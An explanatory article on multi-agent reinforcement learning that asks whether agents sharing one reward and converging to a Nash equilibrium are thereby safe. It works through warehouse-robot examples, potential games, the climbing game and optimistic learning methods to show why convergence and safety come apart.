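# Does convergence under a shared reward make multi-agent learning safe when agents differ in speed, information or ability?

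## What shared reward, convergence and safety mean

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in the same environment. An agent is anything that chooses actions under the control of a learning program, such as a robot, a player in a computer game or a trading program. Each agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase it. In many systems the designers give every agent the same number at the same moment. This is a shared reward, also called a common reward, a common payoff or a team reward.

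Suppose two warehouse robots carry shelves to a packing station. Both receive one point whenever either of them delivers a shelf, and over some weeks both learn to do the job well. The operator then upgrades the software on one robot, which makes it faster than the other, and leaves the reward unchanged. Is the pair still safe to work beside, and did the shared reward ever give a reason to think it was?

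The case is simple but realistic. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) describes a warehouse with a hundred robots, whose designers can either reward each robot for the orders it completes itself or reward all of them whenever any robot completes one. *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Logistics with Robotic and Human Co-Workers* (Krnjaic, Steleac and Albrecht, 2022) considers dozens of mobile robots working alongside human pickers. A manager agent assigns goals to the workers, and all of them learn to optimise one global objective, such as the pick rate, which is roughly the number of items collected in a given time.

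People hope a shared reward will remove the danger partly because it gives no agent a reason to gain by harming another. In the textbook's example of self-driving cars, every car aims to avoid a collision, but each also aims to cut its own travel time, so one car can gain by making another brake. Two robots with the same reward have no such incentive, because anything that lowers one robot's reward lowers the other's equally. Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2019) write in *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* that in a team "interests are perfectly aligned".

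The other support is a mathematical proof. In *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021) prove that agents who each improve their own behaviour independently will approach a stable arrangement in a class of games that includes every game with a shared reward. Games in this class have a potential function, a single quantity that tracks every agent's gains. The guarantee is useful because, according to Albrecht and colleagues, all known convergence results for several learners hold only in restricted kinds of game.

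The survey *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) states the expectation most confidently. It argues that since all agents earn the same reward, one can treat the team as a single agent whose actions are combinations of the members' actions, so algorithms with a guarantee for one agent "can be safely applied". Here "safely" means that the guarantee still holds for the team, which is unrelated to whether a robot runs into somebody. Most of the intuitive appeal of a shared reward as a safety measure comes from confusing these two meanings. Whether the first kind of safety ever implies the second needs testing, which requires some definitions.

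### Policies, equilibria and the team optimum

A state describes the environment at one moment, including where the robots and shelves are and what each robot is carrying. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions from what it observes. It may be deterministic, with one action for each state, or it may assign probabilities to several actions. A joint policy consists of one policy for each agent. It is usually written π, with πᵢ for agent i's policy and π₋ᵢ for the other agents' policies.

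Agents normally act many times in a row, so what they try to increase is a sum of rewards over time, with later rewards counting a little less:

V(π) = the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 at every step is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100 in total. In general each agent has its own V. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines a team game as one in which every player gets the same reward. The players in a team game therefore share a single V. They can differ from one another and need not all be machines, so the definition also covers the assistance game, in which a person and an AI system play together. The AI's payoff in that game is by assumption the same as the person's, even if the AI has yet to learn what the person wants.

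A small example is enough to explain the remaining terms. Suppose the two robots must meet at either the north gate or the south gate to hand over a shelf, and each has to set off before it knows where the other is going. The north gate is nearer to the packing station, so a meeting there is worth more. If they go to different gates, they deliver nothing.

| | Robot B goes north | Robot B goes south |
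|---|---|---|
| **Robot A goes north** | 10 | 0 |
| **Robot A goes south** | 0 | 6 |

Each cell holds one number because both robots receive it.

A best response is a policy that earns an agent the most reward, given the other agents' policies. If B goes north, A's best response is north, which earns 10 rather than 0. If B goes south, A's best response is south, which earns 6 rather than 0. A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy in which every agent's policy is a best response to the others, so no agent can gain by changing its policy alone. In symbols, π* is a Nash equilibrium if V(πᵢ, π*₋ᵢ) ≤ V(π*) for every agent i and every policy πᵢ.

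Both robots going north is a Nash equilibrium. So is both going south, because a robot that switched by itself would take the team from 6 down to 0. The pair would do better by switching together, but the definition considers only one robot switching at a time. In a third equilibrium, each robot picks north with probability 0.375 and south with probability 0.625. Against such a partner, north earns 10 × 0.375 = 3.75 and south earns 6 × 0.625 = 3.75, so neither robot can improve on its own. The pair averages 3.75, which is less than it would earn if both robots always went to the same gate, whether north or south.

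The team optimum is the joint policy with the highest shared reward, which in this table is both agents going north. It is always a Nash equilibrium, because no agent can raise the shared reward by changing its policy alone. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022) credits this "obvious point" to the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner, writing in 1972. But a Nash equilibrium need not be the team optimum. Both agents going south is also an equilibrium, yet with γ = 0.9, meeting at the south gate forever is worth 60, compared with 100 at the north gate. Yongacoglu and colleagues use a similar table, with costs in place of rewards, to point out that the gap between an equilibrium and the team optimum can be arbitrarily large.

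Learning programs rarely reach an exact equilibrium, so theorists often use an approximate version. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no agent could gain more than a small amount ε by changing its strategy alone. Despite the name, it may not be close to a true equilibrium. Albrecht and colleagues give a two-player game in which the players' payoffs are almost identical and the only true equilibrium pays each player 100. The game also has an approximate equilibrium, with ε = 1, that pays each player 1.

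### Convergence and safety

Learning produces a sequence of joint policies, π⁰, π¹, π² and so on, one after each round of experience. The sequence converges if it approaches a fixed target as the number of rounds goes to infinity. Albrecht and colleagues take the target to be a solution of the game, typically a Nash equilibrium. Their main criterion is that the joint policy itself approaches this solution, but they also list weaker criteria. One requires only that the average reward over all rounds so far approaches the reward of an equilibrium, so the policies may keep changing forever.

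All of these criteria concern the limit of learning, so they don't constrain the joint policy after any particular number of rounds. The textbook notes that they leave open how agents perform while they learn. This hardly matters for robots in a simulator, where no people are present. *JaxRobotarium* (2025), a toolkit for training robot teams in simulation and then running them on real machines, trains four robots on a warehouse task for 3 million time steps and three robots on a shelf-delivery task for 20 million. But a robot that keeps learning after its upgrade makes its mistakes on the warehouse floor, where people may be working.

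Safety needs a definition that does not mention the reward, because if "safe" meant "earns a high shared reward", a team at its optimum would be safe by definition. So let H(π) be the expected number of near-misses between robots and people per thousand deliveries when the robots follow π, and say that π is safe if H(π) is at most 1. Whoever is responsible for the warehouse chooses which harm to measure and where to set the limit. H is a separate function from V, and the payoff table above does not contain it. For example, the table does not show whether the route to the north gate crosses the pickers' walkway.

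The same separation appears in practice. In the warehouse task of *JaxRobotarium*, the team earns 1 point for each package loaded and 3 for each package delivered, while collisions have a weight of 0. Two runs with the same loads and deliveries therefore score the same, however often the robots collide. A barrier function in the controller, separate from the component that learns, handles collisions by altering any command that would bring robots too close together.

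An operator could subtract points from the reward for near-misses. This is often sensible, but it allows harm to be traded for other reward, and whether the penalty is large enough to keep H below the limit still depends on what the robots end up doing.

Convergence is about whether the robots' policies settle as they learn, while safety is about what happens when the robots carry out a particular policy. Neither implies the other from the definitions alone. If both gates are far from any walkway, the robots could switch between north and south for as long as they run, never converging, without putting a picker at risk. If one gate instead sends them through the pickers' walkway, they could quickly settle on it and stay there because neither gains by switching alone.

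### Ways in which the agents can differ

"Faster" was a loose description of the upgrade, because it could mean either that the robot now learns faster or that it moves and reacts faster.

An agent's learning speed is how far it shifts its policy at each update, which the learning rate controls. Suppose each robot in the table starts by choosing north half the time. Each robot's expected reward rises by 2 for each unit of extra probability on north (10 × 0.5 − 6 × 0.5), and a simple learning rule moves the probability by the learning rate times that slope. A robot with a learning rate of 0.01 goes from 0.50 to 0.52, while an upgraded partner with a learning rate of 0.1 goes from 0.50 to 0.70 in the same update. Identical machines can also learn at different speeds. Albrecht and colleagues trace differences in learning rates to differences in the agents' rewards and observations, and a shared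 reward removes only the first cause.

Speed of action is how quickly an agent can do something, regardless of what it has learned. *Asynchronous Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) includes a warehouse task in which mobile robots fetch tools for people in workshops. The mobile robots drive to a table and wait while a robot arm searches for the right tool, because the search takes longer than the drive. All the robots share the same reward, but they finish their actions at different times.

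Agents differ in information when they observe different parts of the state, a condition called partial observability. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) describes the Multi-Robot Warehouse, a simulated test environment in which each robot observes only a three-by-three grid of cells and the robots earn a reward only for completed deliveries. The grids are all the same size, but two robots in different aisles see different things. Giving one robot a better camera would add a lasting difference, because that robot would always see more than the other.

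The last difference is in the ability to carry out a strategy. In a foraging game that Albrecht and colleagues use throughout their book, each robot has a skill level, and a group can lift an item only if its members' levels add up to at least the item's level. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood measure ability by taking the range between the worst and the best an agent could earn, given what the others do, and calculating what share of that range it obtains. Say robot A goes to the north gate, and B heads there too, but a navigation fault takes B to the south gate three times in ten. B could have earned anything from 0 to 10 and earns 7 on average, so its capability is 0.7. A's upgrade may also have given it a manoeuvre that B cannot perform at all, such as a hand-over without stopping.

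Sourbut and colleagues distinguish capability from alignment, which they define as how similar two players' preferences are. Alignment is a feature of the game, and capability is a feature of how the agents play it, so any degree of one can occur with any degree of the other. A shared reward makes the robots maximally aligned, but it doesn't make them equally fast, well informed or able.

Even if the upgraded robot and its partner learn to play a Nash equilibrium, that equilibrium may not meet the safety condition. The theorem that guarantees convergence to an equilibrium may also not apply to them. In the model of Leonardos and colleagues, all agents observe the state, act at every step and update at the same time with the same learning rate, but each may have its own set of actions. A robot that can merely do more things than its partner therefore still fits the model, and only the safety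 of the equilibrium is in doubt. If the robot sees what its partner cannot, acts between its partner's actions or updates at its own rate, it no longer fits the model as written, so the proof needs checking too.

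## Why agents with a shared reward converge

Whether the convergence proof still holds when the robots differ depends on what the proof relies on. It starts from a fact about one robot changing while the other stays the same.

Suppose robot A goes to the south gate and robot B to the north gate, so the pair earns 0. If A switches to north and B stays, their shared reward rises to 10, so both robots gain 10. In any team game, when agent i alone changes its policy from πᵢ to πᵢ′, its gain is V(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − V(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ). Every other agent gains the same amount because all the agents have the same V.

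Suppose the agents take turns, and each one switches policy only if that raises its reward. Every switch raises V, so the agents can never return to a joint policy they have left. Two robots that each pick one of two gates have four joint policies, so they can switch at most three times. A hundred robots with ten routes each have 10¹⁰⁰ joint policies, which is still a finite number, so they must stop too. They stop only when no agent can gain by switching alone, which is a Nash equilibrium. This argument proves that the process ends, but it gives no useful limit on how long it takes.

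The argument for convergence also depends on a single quantity that rises with every switch of strategy, whichever agent makes it. *Equilibria in Sequential Allocation* (2017) describes a game that has no such quantity. Two agents take turns receiving objects from a set of ten, based on the preferences they report, and either agent may misreport to get a better bundle. The proof lists five successive misreports that lead the pair into a cycle, although each one helps the agent who makes it.

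In a team game, agents converge whatever order they move in, provided that every agent with something to gain eventually gets a turn. In other games, the order can determine whether they converge. *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* (2021) covers all games, most of which have no potential function, and lets players switch to their best responses one at a time. If the players move in a fixed rotation, the share of games in which they reach an equilibrium in deterministic strategies goes to 0 as the number of players or actions grows. If the next player is chosen at random and there are more than two players, the share goes to 1 among the games that have such an equilibrium.

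### Updating at the same moment

Robots that learn on the job don't usually take turns changing their behaviour. Suppose A went north last time and B went south, and each now picks its best response to the other's last move. A heads south, expecting a reward of 6, and B heads north, expecting 10. They miss each other and earn 0. The same calculation then sends A back north and B back south, and this can repeat forever. Each robot would have gained if the other had stayed put, so neither has miscalculated.

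Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025), in *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games*, prove that such cycling is the normal outcome for two players in a large class of games. They draw the common payoff of every pair of actions at random and let both players best-respond simultaneously. If the players have enough actions, then with probability at least 1 − ε they fall into a two-step cycle within log ε / log(3/4) rounds, which is about 16 rounds for ε = 0.01. As at the gates, the pair alternates between two mismatches, each of which combines one player's half of one equilibrium with the other player's half of another. In simulations with three or more players, play instead reaches an equilibrium with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of actions grows. Payoffs in a real warehouse are not random, so these probabilities don't carry over directly,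 but the two-player result shows that a pair of robots with a shared reward can still get stuck in a cycle.

There are two standard remedies. The agents can update one after another, or they can all update together in small steps.

Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, develop the remedy of updating agents one at a time and begin with an example of why it is needed. Two agents each choose a number, and both receive the product as their reward. Each agent draws its number from a bell curve of fixed width and learns only where to centre it. The centres start at −0.25 and 0.25, so the expected reward is −0.0625. The first agent can gain by moving its centre up, because its partner's is positive, and the second can gain by moving down, because its partner's is negative. The limit on how far a policy may change in one update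 lets each centre move by 1. If both agents move that far at once, the centres land on 0.75 and −0.75 and the expected reward falls to −0.5625. If the first agent moves alone, the expected reward rises to 0.1875. Its centre is now positive, so the second agent moves up to 1.25, which raises the expected reward to about 0.94.

The general procedure relies on a lemma about advantages, where the advantage of an action is how much more reward it brings than the current policy does on average. Kuba and colleagues prove that the advantage of a joint action is the sum of the agents' individual advantages, if each agent's advantage is calculated given the choices of the agents before it. So the agents update in sequence, and each one maximises its estimated gain, given the new policies of the agents before it, minus a penalty that grows with the distance from its old policy. An agent can always contribute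 zero by keeping its old policy, so no update needs to lower the total, and the shared reward never falls between rounds. This works for any order of agents, even if they have different sets of actions.

But every agent needs to know how its predecessors have changed. A manufacturer that trains all its robots together can supply this information, while two companies whose robots meet in the same building may be unable or unwilling to. *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) places the two practical algorithms from this work in a wider family of sequential methods and derives theoretical properties for them directly from that family.

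Many systems give every agent the same policy, which is simpler. Kuba and colleagues use a game to show how much reward this can lose. An even number of agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team earns 1 only if one particular half chooses 0 and the other half chooses 1, or the reverse. Agents with separate policies can earn 1 every time, but agents that share a policy can do no better than each flipping a coin, which succeeds in 2 cases out of 1,024 for ten agents. A shared policy is also impractical when an upgraded robot's partner cannot perform the same actions.

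Small steps need no such coordination. Let p and q be the probabilities with which A and B go north, so the expected reward is 10pq + 6(1 − p)(1 − q). If p changes by Δp and q by Δq, the reward changes by

(16q − 6)Δp + (16p − 6)Δq + 16ΔpΔq

The terms with a single Δ are what each robot would gain by changing alone, and the last term is the effect of both changing together. Suppose A always goes north (p = 1) and B always goes south (q = 0). If both switch completely, so that Δp = −1 and Δq = 1, the separate gains are 6 and 10 and the joint term is −16, so the reward stays at 0. If each robot instead changes its probability by 0.01 times its own slope, Δp is −0.06 and Δq is 0.1. The separate gains are then 0.36 and 1 and the joint term is −0.096, so the reward rises from 0 to 1.264. The joint term is a product of the two changes, so it shrinks much faster than the gains as the steps get smaller.

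After this first step, A shifts towards south for five updates, until p is about 0.85, while B's probability of going north climbs to 0.43. From then on A also does better by going north, and after the twelfth update both robots always go north. With a learning rate of 0.2 instead of 0.01, each robot switches entirely to the other gate at every update, so they swap endlessly again.

### Many states, one gradient

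A working robot faces many states, so we can put the probabilities in A's policy for all of them in one long list, followed by B's. The gradient of V is a list of the same length that holds the slope of V for each probability, which is how fast V rises as that probability rises. It splits into a block of slopes for A and a block for B.

In independent policy gradient, each agent computes the gradient of its own reward with respect to its own probabilities and takes a step in that direction, treating the other agents as part of the environment. With a shared reward, the gradient each agent computes is its own block of the gradient of V. When A and B update at once with the same learning rate, their combined update is a single step of gradient ascent on V. After such a step an agent's probabilities may no longer add up to 1, so the agent moves to the nearest list that does. Leonardos and colleagues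 prove that making this correction separately for each agent gives the same result as a joint correction. Two robots that know nothing of each other therefore update their policies exactly as a single program adjusting both would.

If the learning rate is small enough that V's slopes don't change much within a step, every step raises V by at least a fixed multiple of the squared distance moved. V has an upper limit, so the agents must eventually take a very small step. At that point every agent's own slopes are nearly flat. Leonardos and colleagues then borrow a result from the theory of single agents, which shows that an agent whose slopes are flat already has a best response as long as the others' policies stay fixed. This rules out an agent being stuck on a minor peak with a much better policy out of reach. But the result holds for one agent at a time and not for the team as a whole, so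 the agents may settle on any of several equilibria, including a bad one.

Two other groups prove convergence for different learning rules. Fox, McAleer and colleagues (2021), in *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games*, study a rule in which an agent multiplies the probability of each action by an exponential function of that action's advantage, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. When a good action has a tiny probability, this rule moves faster than ordinary gradient steps, because the slopes are close to zero there. Maheshwari, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Independent and Decentralized Learning in Markov Potential Games*, do not assume that agents can compute slopes. Their agents see only the state and their own rewards, and may not know that other agents exist. In the table, n is the number of agents, A the largest number of actions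 any agent has, and γ the discount factor.

| | What each agent uses | Step size | What the theorem guarantees | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardos and colleagues, exact | Exact slopes of its own value | (1 − γ)³ / (2nγA) | At least one of the first T joint policies is an ε-Nash equilibrium | T grows as 1/ε² |
| Leonardos and colleagues, sampled | Slopes estimated from trial runs, with some random exploration | Shrinks as ε⁴ | The same, in expectation | T grows as 1/ε⁶ |
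| Fox and colleagues | Exact advantages of its own actions | Constant, below (1 − γ)³ / (27n²A²M) | The joint policy itself approaches a Nash equilibrium | None given |
| Maheshwari and colleagues | The state and its own rewards | Decreasing over time | The joint policy approaches the set of Nash equilibria with probability 1 | None given |

The number M measures how differently two policies can divide their time among the states. All these theorems assume that there are finitely many states and actions and that every agent observes the state. Maheshwari and colleagues leave agents with incomplete information about the state to future work, and *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) studies such agents in the special case of decoupled dynamics.

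The speeds in the table are worst-case bounds. For the two robots meeting repeatedly at the gates, let γ = 0.9 and rescale the rewards so that a meeting at the north gate gives a reward of 1. The exact-slope theorem then gives a bound of about 5.8 billion updates to reach an equilibrium with ε = 0.1, which is 1% of the team optimum's value. The problem took twelve updates in the example above. Halving ε multiplies the bound by 4 with exact slopes and by 64 with sampled ones. The sampled bound also holds only on average. To get a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ, Leonardos and colleagues have to multiply the number of updates by 1/δ⁴, which is a factor of 100 million for 99% certainty. They call the resulting guarantee weaker than one would want.

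In practice people use much larger steps than the theorems permit. Leonardos and colleagues train eight agents with a learning rate of 0.0001, although their formula allows only roughly 0.00000001, and all the runs they report reach the same equilibrium. At 0.001 their agents no longer converged reliably. The theorem therefore explains why the method works, but an operator has to find out by trial how large a step still allows convergence, and the answer may differ from one warehouse to the next. A badly chosen step can also do more than slow learning down. Fox and colleagues point to earlier work in which a closely related rule behaves chaotically in potential games when the steps are large.

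Agents may also pass through an equilibrium without staying there. The guarantee of Leonardos and colleagues covers at least one of the first T joint policies but doesn't identify which one, so an operator who stops training at update T and ships the result may not have the equilibrium. Fox and colleagues prove the stronger property that the policies converge to an equilibrium, called last-iterate convergence, but they don't estimate how long it takes.

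The agents in Maheshwari and colleagues' theorem need to know the least about the world, but the theorem sets stricter conditions on how they learn. Each agent keeps an estimate of how good each of its actions is in each state, and shifts its policy a little towards the action that currently looks best. The estimates must change faster than the policies, by a factor that grows without limit, so that each agent evaluates its partners as though their policies were fixed. One agent's policy must also change slowly compared with another agent's estimates. Agents may use different step sizes, but the ratio between them must stay within fixed limits. The agents must also keep visiting every state, which they do partly by taking occasional random actions. The theorem requires these random actions for as long as learning continues, so agents learning on a warehouse floor would keep taking them around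 people.

### A potential is weaker than a shared reward

These proofs require only a potential function Φ, not a shared reward. Φ changes by exactly as much as an agent's value whenever that agent alone changes its policy. A game over many steps and states that has such a function is called a Markov potential game, and all the theorems in the table are about these games. In a team game, V itself is a potential. Many other games have one too, and in some of them the agents converge to an outcome that is worse for all of them than another possible outcome.

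The best-known case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each entry in the table gives A's payoff, then B's, then the potential in brackets.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 (0) | 0, 5 (2) |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 (2) | 1, 1 (3) |

If B cooperates and A switches from cooperating to defecting, A gains 5 − 3 = 2, and the potential rises from 0 to 2. If B defects and A makes the same switch, A gains 1 − 0 = 1, and the potential rises from 2 to 3. The game is symmetric, so the same holds for B. Every switch to defection raises the potential, which is highest at mutual defection, the only equilibrium. The convergence theorem therefore applies, and independent learners end up earning 1 each instead of the 3 each they would have earned had they kept cooperating.

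The reason is visible in a formula that holds in every potential game. Each agent's value is the sum of the potential and a term that its own policy cannot affect:

Vᵢ(π) = Φ(π) + Uᵢ(π₋ᵢ)

In the prisoner's dilemma, A's extra term is 3 when B cooperates and −2 when B defects. If both are cooperating and B switches to defecting, the potential rises by 2, which is B's gain. A's extra term falls by 5, so A loses 3 overall. B's learning rule doesn't account for that loss, because the extra term appears only in A's value. A cannot undo the fall either, because the term depends only on B's policy.

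With a shared reward, one can set Φ = V. The extra terms are then zero for every agent, so no agent can profit at another's expense, which convergence alone does not guarantee. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) study a Markov potential game between a person and an AI agent. They prove that, under an added condition, whenever the agent gains by acting more autonomously, the person's value does not fall.

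Ordinary traffic has the same structure as the prisoner's dilemma, in a milder form. Fox and colleagues use congestion games as their leading example of a potential game in which the players have separate rewards. Suppose a robot takes 1 minute to cross an aisle alone, 2 minutes when two robots are in it, and 3 minutes when there are three. The potential for three robots is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 minutes, and the agents lower it because it is built from travel times. When the third robot enters, the potential rises by 3 minutes, which is that robot's own crossing time. The potential leaves out the extra minute that each of the other two robots loses. If each robot's reward depends only on its own travel time, they will all converge, but perhaps to a pattern with too many robots in the short aisle. If the reward depends on the team's total travel time, the third robot's decision takes account of all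 5 minutes.

A shared reward also makes it easier to verify that a game is a Markov potential game. If all agents receive the same reward in every state, the game is one, however their actions move them between states. If their rewards differ, the whole game may not have a potential even when each state does. Leonardos and colleagues show this with a two-state game. In one state agent A receives 2 and agent B receives nothing, and in the other the rewards are reversed. The agents' actions don't affect these immediate rewards, so each state on its own is trivially a potential game. But the agents stay in the same state if they choose the same action and move to the other if they choose different actions. In the state that rewards A, A therefore wants to match B's action and B wants to avoid matching, so no pair of deterministic policies satisfies both. A Markov potential game always has an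 equilibrium in deterministic policies, so this game cannot be one.

### Outside potential games

A warehouse operator can leave the class of potential games without noticing, for example by adding a bonus for whichever robot reaches a shelf first. Small departures may do little harm. In simulations, Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues find that games with highly correlated but not identical payoffs behave much like potential games. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) is part of a line of work on games that have only an approximate potential.

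For games with no such structure, the known results are much weaker. Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026) review them in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*. Learning has good guarantees in two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss. With general rewards, computer scientists believe that even computing a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game is intractable. Theorists therefore often settle for a coarse correlated equilibrium, a probability distribution over joint policies such that no player would do better by committing in advance to some other policy while the rest follow the distribution. In one-shot games, independent learners with standard guarantees reach it on average. In games with many states, they may not be able to do so in any reasonable time. Assuming a widely used conjecture about how hard such problems are, the paper proves that, for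 every fixed discount factor, no algorithm can always compute accurate coarse correlated equilibria of a manageable size in polynomial time.

They also give a learning rule that does reach these equilibria. It works for independent learners without any restriction on the rewards, but the time it needs grows faster than any polynomial, though slower than an exponential. For games that last H steps, the error after T rounds of play shrinks in proportion to T^(−3/(3H + 1)). Halving the error therefore takes about 40 times as many rounds when the game lasts 5 steps, and about 1,300 times as many when it lasts 10. The agents reach an equilibrium only when their play is averaged over its whole history, and their joint policy in any given round may be far from an equilibrium.

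## Why a team can settle on an unsafe equilibrium

Even in a team game, the convergence theorems guarantee only that the agents reach some Nash equilibrium, which may not be the best one. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes the difficulty that remains under a common payoff as equilibrium selection, or getting separate agents to settle on the same optimum. Selection matters for safety whenever one equilibrium prevents a harm that another allows.

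### A precaution that takes two robots

Suppose, as an invented example, that a pallet starts to lean over the pickers' walkway. Robot A can see the pallet and post an alert. Robot B can straighten it but learns of the problem only by checking the alerts. Posting an alert lowers the team's reward by 5 because it takes time, and so does checking. The reward drops by 50 if the pallet falls, which happens unless A posts an alert and B checks. Each robot decides without knowing what the other will do.

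| | B checks | B does not check |
|---|---|---|
| **A flags** | −10 | −55 |
| **A does not flag** | −55 | −50 |

If neither robot acts, the team gets −50. If A starts flagging alone, the team gets −55, because flagging lowers the reward by 5 and the pallet still falls. The same is true if B starts checking alone. Neither robot acting is therefore a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that either robot would do worse by switching alone, even though the reward counts the accident in full. (Harm that the reward leaves out is a separate problem.) Both robots acting is also a strict equilibrium, and it gives the team its highest reward.

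Which of the two the robots reach depends on where they start. Let x be the probability that A flags and y the probability that B checks. The expected reward is

V = −50 − 5x − 5y + 50xy

so A's slope is 50y − 5 and B's is 50x − 5. A learns to flag more often only if B checks more than 10% of the time, and B learns to check more often only if A flags more than 10% of the time. If both start at one half, both slopes are 20 and the robots learn to act. If both start at 0.05, both slopes are −2.5 and the robots learn to do nothing.

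When one robot starts above 10% and the other below, the outcome depends on the sum of the slopes, 50(x + y) − 10, which is negative if x + y is below 0.2. If the robots learn at the same speed and in small steps, x + y keeps falling from a start below 0.2 until neither robot acts, and keeps rising from a start above 0.2 until both act. The unsafe starts form a triangle with two sides of length 0.2 inside a square with sides of length 1, so a pair that starts at random has a 0.2 × 0.2 / 2 = 2% chance of learning to ignore leaning pallets.

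Raising the penalty shrinks the triangle. If the penalty for a fall is L, the boundary moves to x + y = 10/L and the unsafe share becomes 50/L². That is 0.5% for a penalty of 100 and 0.02% for 500. The share never reaches zero because, whatever the penalty, a flag that nobody checks lowers the reward by 5 and prevents nothing.

Assuming uniformly random starts also understates how hard the safe behavior can be to learn. Suppose the robots were trained in a simulator without leaning pallets, where flagging and checking only wasted time, and each now does its part 1% of the time. They will learn to flag and check only if the penalty is above 500, ten times the actual loss from the fall. If each does its part 0.1% of the time, the penalty has to exceed 5,000.

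Larger teams are also more likely to settle on the unsafe equilibrium. Suppose the precaution prevents a loss of 50 but works only if all five robots act. Each robot that acts lowers the shared reward by 5, and each starts by acting half the time. The other four all act with probability 1/16, so a robot that acts prevents an average loss of 50/16, or about 3.1. This is less than 5, so all five learn to stop acting, although the full precaution would lower the reward by only 25. Two robots that each started by acting half the time would have learned to act.

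### The climbing game

Claus and Boutilier (1998) studied this problem in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, using agents that learn a value for each action by trial and error. One of their examples is the climbing game, in which one agent picks a row of a table, the other picks a column, and both receive the number in that cell as their reward.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Row average |
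|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 |
| **Row 2** | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.7 |
| **Row 3** | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.7 |

The best joint action, row 1 with column 1, gives a reward of 11. But at the start of learning each agent tries its actions more or less at random, so the row agent gets −6.3 on average from row 1 and 1.7 from row 3. It moves to row 3, and the column agent moves to column 3 for the same reason. There they get 5. The row agent then finds that row 2 gives 6 against column 3, and the column agent finds that column 2 gives 7 against row 2. They stop at 7, because the team's reward would fall to −30 if either agent tried its first action alone.

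*Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes the same path and calls the cause relative overgeneralisation, in which a worse equilibrium looks better because its actions earn a higher average reward with arbitrary partners. An agent prefers its part of the best joint action only if its partner already plays the other part most of the time. If the partner's other two actions are equally likely, the row agent prefers row 1 only when the column agent picks column 1 more than 61% of the time, and the column agent prefers column 1 only when the row agent picks row 1 more than 65% of the time.

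Claus and Boutilier prove that their learners reach an equilibrium with probability approaching 1, but they note that it may not be optimal. The proof requires the agents to explore less and less, which makes them settle but also makes them increasingly unlikely to get from 7 to 11. To do so without hitting −30, they would have to try their first actions at the same time or go through row 3, where they would earn 0 along the way.

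Learners favour actions that do tolerably well whatever the partner does, and in many settings those actions are also the safe ones. In the climbing game, for example, learners avoid the −30 payoff, which is the safe behaviour if −30 stands for a collision. But flagging a pallet does poorly when the partner rarely checks, so learners may not favour it even where it is the safe action.

For the same reason, a higher penalty can make a team more likely to settle on a worse equilibrium. Another of Claus and Boutilier's games has two equilibria with a reward of 10 and one with a reward of 2, and it penalizes agents that try to coordinate on a 10 but aim for different ones. Their learners reached a 10 less often as the penalty grew, and at −100 the agents are virtually certain to settle for 2.

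A small change gives the pallet game the same feature. Suppose a robot that acts alone also causes a collision, with a further penalty of 50. Each slope becomes 150 times the partner's probability of acting, minus 55, and the share of starting points that lead to the unsafe equilibrium rises from 2% to about 27%. If the operator makes the penalties for both kinds of accident ten times as large, that share falls only to about 23%.

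### Remedies and their limits

The oldest remedy is optimism, where an agent judges each action by the best result it can bring, assuming its partner will learn to match it. In the climbing game, the best results for the three rows are 11, 7 and 5, so the row agent chooses row 1. In the pallet game, A's best result is −10 if it flags and −50 if it does not, so A flags from the start.

Claus and Boutilier tested optimism on the game with two 10s, setting the penalty to −10. Agents that looked only at best results did poorly because they had no way to agree on which 10 to aim for. Agents that weighted the best result by how likely the partner was to match it reached a 10 every time, but this method requires each agent to observe its partner's actions. Claus and Boutilier thought little could be done for agents that see only their own actions and rewards.

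Later methods build optimism into agents of that kind. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) has each agent sample several possible next states and learn from the one with the highest estimated value. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) sets every negative advantage to zero, so a bad outcome no longer lowers the probability of the action that led to it. This second method beat strong baselines on 13 of 19 tasks and matched them on the rest.

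Optimism can be unsafe because bad results don't always come from an unprepared partner. Suppose a shortcut across the pickers' walkway gives a reward of 12 on nine trips out of ten and −200 on the tenth, when somebody is there. The average reward is −9.2, but an agent that keeps only the best result values the shortcut at 12.

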